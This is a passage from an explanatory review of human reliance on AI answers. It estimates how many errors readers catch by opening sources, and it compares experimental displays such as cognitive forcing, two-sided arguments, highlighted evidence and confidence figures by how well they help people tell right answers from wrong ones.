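So out of 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, readers catch 25 errors by opening the sources. That is 0.25% of all answers, or one in 20 of the wrong ones. Readers miss the other 475 errors unless they notice them in some other way. This result depends heavily on how often people open sources.

| Answers with a source opened | Errors caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|
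| 1%, as in Pew's data | 2.5 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 25%, as in the Theta experiment | 62.5 |

The example assumes that people are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. If suspicion made them twice as likely to check the wrong ones, they would catch 50 errors instead of 25.

On the other hand, it may be optimistic to assume that opening a source exposes half of the errors, since people in the Theta experiment still accepted most of the wrong answers after opening one. A source can't reveal an error if it doesn't mention the claim or contains the same mistake.

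Citations also slightly raise trust among people who never open them. If that makes one reader in 100 accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected, it adds 5 accepted errors per 10,000 answers, twice as many as readers would catch by clicking at the rate Pew found.

### When a few readers check for everyone

Editors who publish their full methods would reply that a few careful readers can protect all the others.

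This could work well for AI answers that many people receive. Under the assumptions above, each reader of a wrong answer has a 5% chance of discovering the error. If one in 100 of those people reports it, the answer will get about one report for every 2,000 readers. A wrong answer given to a million people would soon get hundreds of reports, but if only 20 people ever receive it, the chance that anyone reports it is about 1%.

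The reply also requires the answer to stay the same long enough for someone to correct it, but Google's summaries can change between identical searches seconds apart, with one right and the next wrong. Google also has to act on the report, and the correction has to reach later answers.

Publishing a correction may not be enough to stop chatbots from giving misinformation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

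Correcting a source might help more, because a single edit could improve the answers of every system that uses it. For example, when someone asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's summary gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of the pages it cited was a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

Auditors can also be the few who check. The BBC published its first test of AI assistants in February 2025 and later repeated it as part of the EBU study. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51% to 37%. The companies had also released better models in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the BBC.

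## Displays that help people reject wrong answers

Few people check an AI's reasoning or open its sources, so researchers have looked for displays that make checking easier or more likely. Some make people think before they see the AI's answer. Others include an argument against the answer, put evidence beside each claim, or show the AI's confidence. A display can make people reject more wrong answers just by making them reject more answers overall, so the test is whether it improves discrimination (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

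### Making people think first

Pilots and doctors use checklists and required pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. Researchers call these measures "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how they spread from medicine and aviation to work with AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately. With the forcing designs, people either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

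| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, yet overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The paper doesn't report how often people followed right suggestions, but the other figures imply about 72% when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. On these estimates, d′, which measures how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from 0.22 to 0.49, so forcing probably did more than make people more suspicious of all suggestions.

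Whether that is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have chosen correctly about 69% of the time with immediate advice and 65% with forcing.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64).

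Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true of the full task, which included finding the best substitute. But when the AI was wrong, the gains in picking the ingredient were similar, at 21 points for people who enjoy hard thinking and 17 for everyone else.

### Less reliance of every kind

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On logic questions from the US law school entrance test, when the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, people still switched to it 56% of the time. Answering first therefore isn't enough to stop people from accepting wrong advice, but the study didn't test whether it helps, because every participant did it.

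The researchers tried three changes to the advice. One added a sentence reminding people to verify it. Another highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. The third argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. The table covers only cases where people's first answers differed from the advice, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

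| Advice on logic questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

Highlighting made people follow less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and d′ barely changed. The reminder did best, which is surprising because the same sentence accompanied all the advice and so gave no clue about which advice to doubt. It may have prompted some people to think again, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about 100 people, who answered two logic questions each, so a difference of 0.44 in d′ could be due to chance.

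Bo and colleagues measure success by dividing the first column of figures by the second. The reminder raised this ratio significantly (p = 0.04), but that was the only significant result in 12 such tests. The ratio can also rise just because people become more cautious. For example, someone with the unchanged group's d′ who followed only 16% of wrong advice would follow about 23% of right advice, giving a ratio of 1.45 instead of 1.18 with no improvement in judgement.

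The second task shows this kind of caution more clearly. People estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and some of them saw advice without its final calculation. This group moved towards helpful advice 67% of the time and unhelpful advice 57% of the time, compared with 91% and 85% for people who saw the complete advice. Overreliance was therefore 28 points lower, but d′ went from 0.30 to 0.26, so people were no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. Those who saw the incomplete advice also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

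All three changes made the advice seem less helpful. Across the groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

### Arguments on both sides

An AI that argues both for and against a claim might reveal weaknesses that a one-sided explanation would hide. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) with 80 people in five groups of 16. Everyone judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half were true. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

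The table shows how often people's judgements matched ChatGPT's verdict. Only the groups with one-sided explanations saw that verdict, but comparing all the groups shows how far each display moved people towards it. The rates and d′ are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Shown with the claim | Matched when ChatGPT was right | Matched when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
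| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Two-sided arguments greatly reduced overreliance compared with one-sided explanations, but people were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose 21 points on claims that ChatGPT got wrong and fell 14 points on claims it got right. At those rates, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgements only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

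One difficulty is that a model can argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it just repeated that he was third, supposedly based on Wikipedia. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had to guess which rank was right.

Of the reasons people gave for their judgements, 42% were about which side seemed more convincing, and another 27% were that both sides had reached the same answer. This sometimes happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side, and that failure was a useful clue. Newer models may be better at finding the real flaw in a claim, but also at defending a false one.

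Palod and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the later experiment. People accepted both right and wrong answers less often with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones, but the drop was larger for wrong answers.

### Evidence beside each claim

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs were about as accurate overall as people who read one-sided explanations (73% and 74%), and much less likely to be misled when ChatGPT was wrong. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for people who read the explanations. Adding the explanation to the paragraphs saved no time and increased agreement with both right and wrong verdicts. Adding explanations to sources had much the same effect in the Theta experiment.

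Shorter extracts can save time. Irons and colleagues found that three paragraphs helped people check details about as well as a full article did. Their program chose the paragraphs by searching for words from both the question and the AI's answer. If the AI wrongly said a Scottish study took place in Canada, the search could still find a paragraph that mentioned Scotland. But the model had answered all 15 questions correctly at first, so the researchers asked it to make up plausible wrong answers, which might be easier to spot than its natural mistakes.

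Highlighting evidence can also make people worse at checking answers. *HoT* (2025) tested reasoning in which the model highlighted key facts in the question and again where it used them. In the test, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each solution to a maths or reading problem, and half of the solutions were wrong.

| Reasoning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Time |
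|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79% | 28% | 1.39 | 62 seconds |
| With highlighted facts | 84% | 45% | 1.14 | 47 seconds |

Students worked faster with highlights but accepted many more wrong answers. If the two groups were about the same size, the published spreads suggest that chance is unlikely to explain that increase, though it could easily explain the smaller rise in right answers accepted. A highlight shows only that the model used a fact from the question, but students may have assumed that the model used it correctly.

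*HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy on realistic sets of questions, because models are usually right. At these rates, highlights would improve accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The students would then make more correct decisions because they accepted more answers, even though they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The tool in *PaperTrail* shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. It also marks claims that lack support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. This could help readers with missing steps, which they find hard to notice.

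Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, once with this tool and once with a simpler one. The simpler tool already let them click on a sentence to see the source passage word for word, so the experiment tested what the extra detail added.

Average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 (d = 0.44). Reliance, measured as the similarity between the draft and the edited text (1 means no edits), was 0.73 with the simpler tool and 0.75 with the detailed one.

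This measure doesn't show whether people's edits fixed actual errors. Someone who rewrote a correct paragraph would seem to rely on the AI less than someone who changed a single wrong number. The experiment therefore can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong claims, or whether the lower trust was warranted.

People also rated the detailed tool less usable (4.48 out of 7, against 5.05). They had about 20 minutes per task, and a new answer took around 90 seconds to appear. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". People with more time might have acted on their doubts.

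### Steps that people can check separately

Long reasoning is hard to check partly because readers have to remember earlier steps. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model restate in each step the facts that step needed. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

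The experiment compared this format with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its 80 participants each checked four school maths solutions, two of them wrong.

| | Ordinary steps | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| Corrections that led to a right answer | 60% | 36% |

People found the separate steps significantly more useful and easier to use, yet they did slightly worse with them. The performance differences were not statistically significant, so the format may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

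The correction rates cover only people who recognized at least one mistake. Fewer people did so in the group with separate steps (13 of 37, compared with 24 of 43). A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Because each step repeated its context, the solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have offset the benefits. For a short maths problem, remembering the previous line may take less effort than rereading it. The format might be more useful for long arguments, where the relevant fact could be several pages back.

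### Confidence figures that match accuracy

A confidence figure could help people who can't check an answer at all. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers and attaches one of two figures to each:

- 80 answers have a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them are right.
- 20 answers have a confidence of 50%, and 10 of them are right.

Both figures match the AI's real accuracy. Someone who accepted only the first group, without reading any of the answers, would accept 76 of the 86 right answers (88%) and 4 of the 14 wrong ones (29%). Their d′ would be about 1.8, far higher than in any of the experiments above.

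The confidence figures help only because they vary from answer to answer. If the AI gave 86% for every answer, that figure would still match its overall accuracy but, like a track record, wouldn't show which answers to reject.

Real models have some of this information. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' own probabilities matched their accuracy better than people's estimates did. Getting people to use this information has proved harder. Among people in the meals experiment who saw advice at once, also showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference to their choices. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and others in which confidence scores improved the match between people's trust and the AI's accuracy, but didn't improve people's decisions. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had similar scores.

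The highlighted words in the logic experiment also represented confidence, but this was based on the probability the model assigned to each word. A word may have a low probability because several synonyms would fit, even if the model's confidence in the fact is high. Li and Aral's orange highlighting instead reflected whether other web pages supported a claim.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares each design with the alternative tested in the same experiment, with changes in percentage points. The tasks and control groups differed too much between experiments to rank the designs.

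| Design and comparison | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time | Users' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing, against advice at once (Buçinca and colleagues) | about −5 | −16 | Not measured, but one version added a 30-second wait | More complex |
| Reminder to verify, against unchanged advice (Bo and colleagues) | +5 | −12 | Similar | Less helpful |
| Uncertain words highlighted, against unchanged advice (Bo and colleagues) | −14 | −18 | Longer | Less helpful and less accurate |
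| Answer left unstated, against unchanged advice (Bo and colleagues) | −8 | −19 | Longer | Less helpful |
| Two-sided arguments, against one-sided (Si and colleagues) | −14 | −21 | Measured, but no average in the text | Not measured |
| Wikipedia paragraphs, against one-sided explanations (Si and colleagues) | −8 | −19 | 2.5 times as long | Not measured |
| Highlighted facts, against plain reasoning (*HoT*) | +6 | +17 | 24% shorter | Not measured |
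| Claims matched to evidence, against source passages (*PaperTrail*) | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported | Less usable |
| Separate steps, against ordinary steps (Schröppel) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Not measured | More useful and easier |

Most designs that led people to accept fewer wrong answers also led them to accept fewer right ones. People's opinions of a design were a poor guide to how well they performed with it. They liked the separate steps, which didn't help them, and disliked the forcing designs, which helped when the AI was wrong.

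A system could reserve the slower displays for answers that are likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it should substantially improve the decision. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is probably right and source passages when it is probably wrong. Both ideas depend on good confidence estimates.

The next table applies the second idea to the invented AI with two levels of confidence. It assumes that, at either level, people would behave as they did in the experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs.

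| Display | Right answers accepted, out of 86 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 14 | Minutes for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for all | 74.8 | 9.1 | 101 |
| Paragraphs for all | 67.9 | 6.4 | 253 |
| Paragraphs for the 20 doubtful answers, explanations for the rest | 74.0 | 7.2 | 131 |

The mixed display would keep nearly all the benefit of explanations for right answers and about 70% of the benefit of paragraphs for wrong ones, in roughly half the time paragraphs alone would take. None of these experiments tested such a display. People might learn to treat an explanation without paragraphs as a sign that the answer is safe, and so accept all four wrong answers the AI was confident about.
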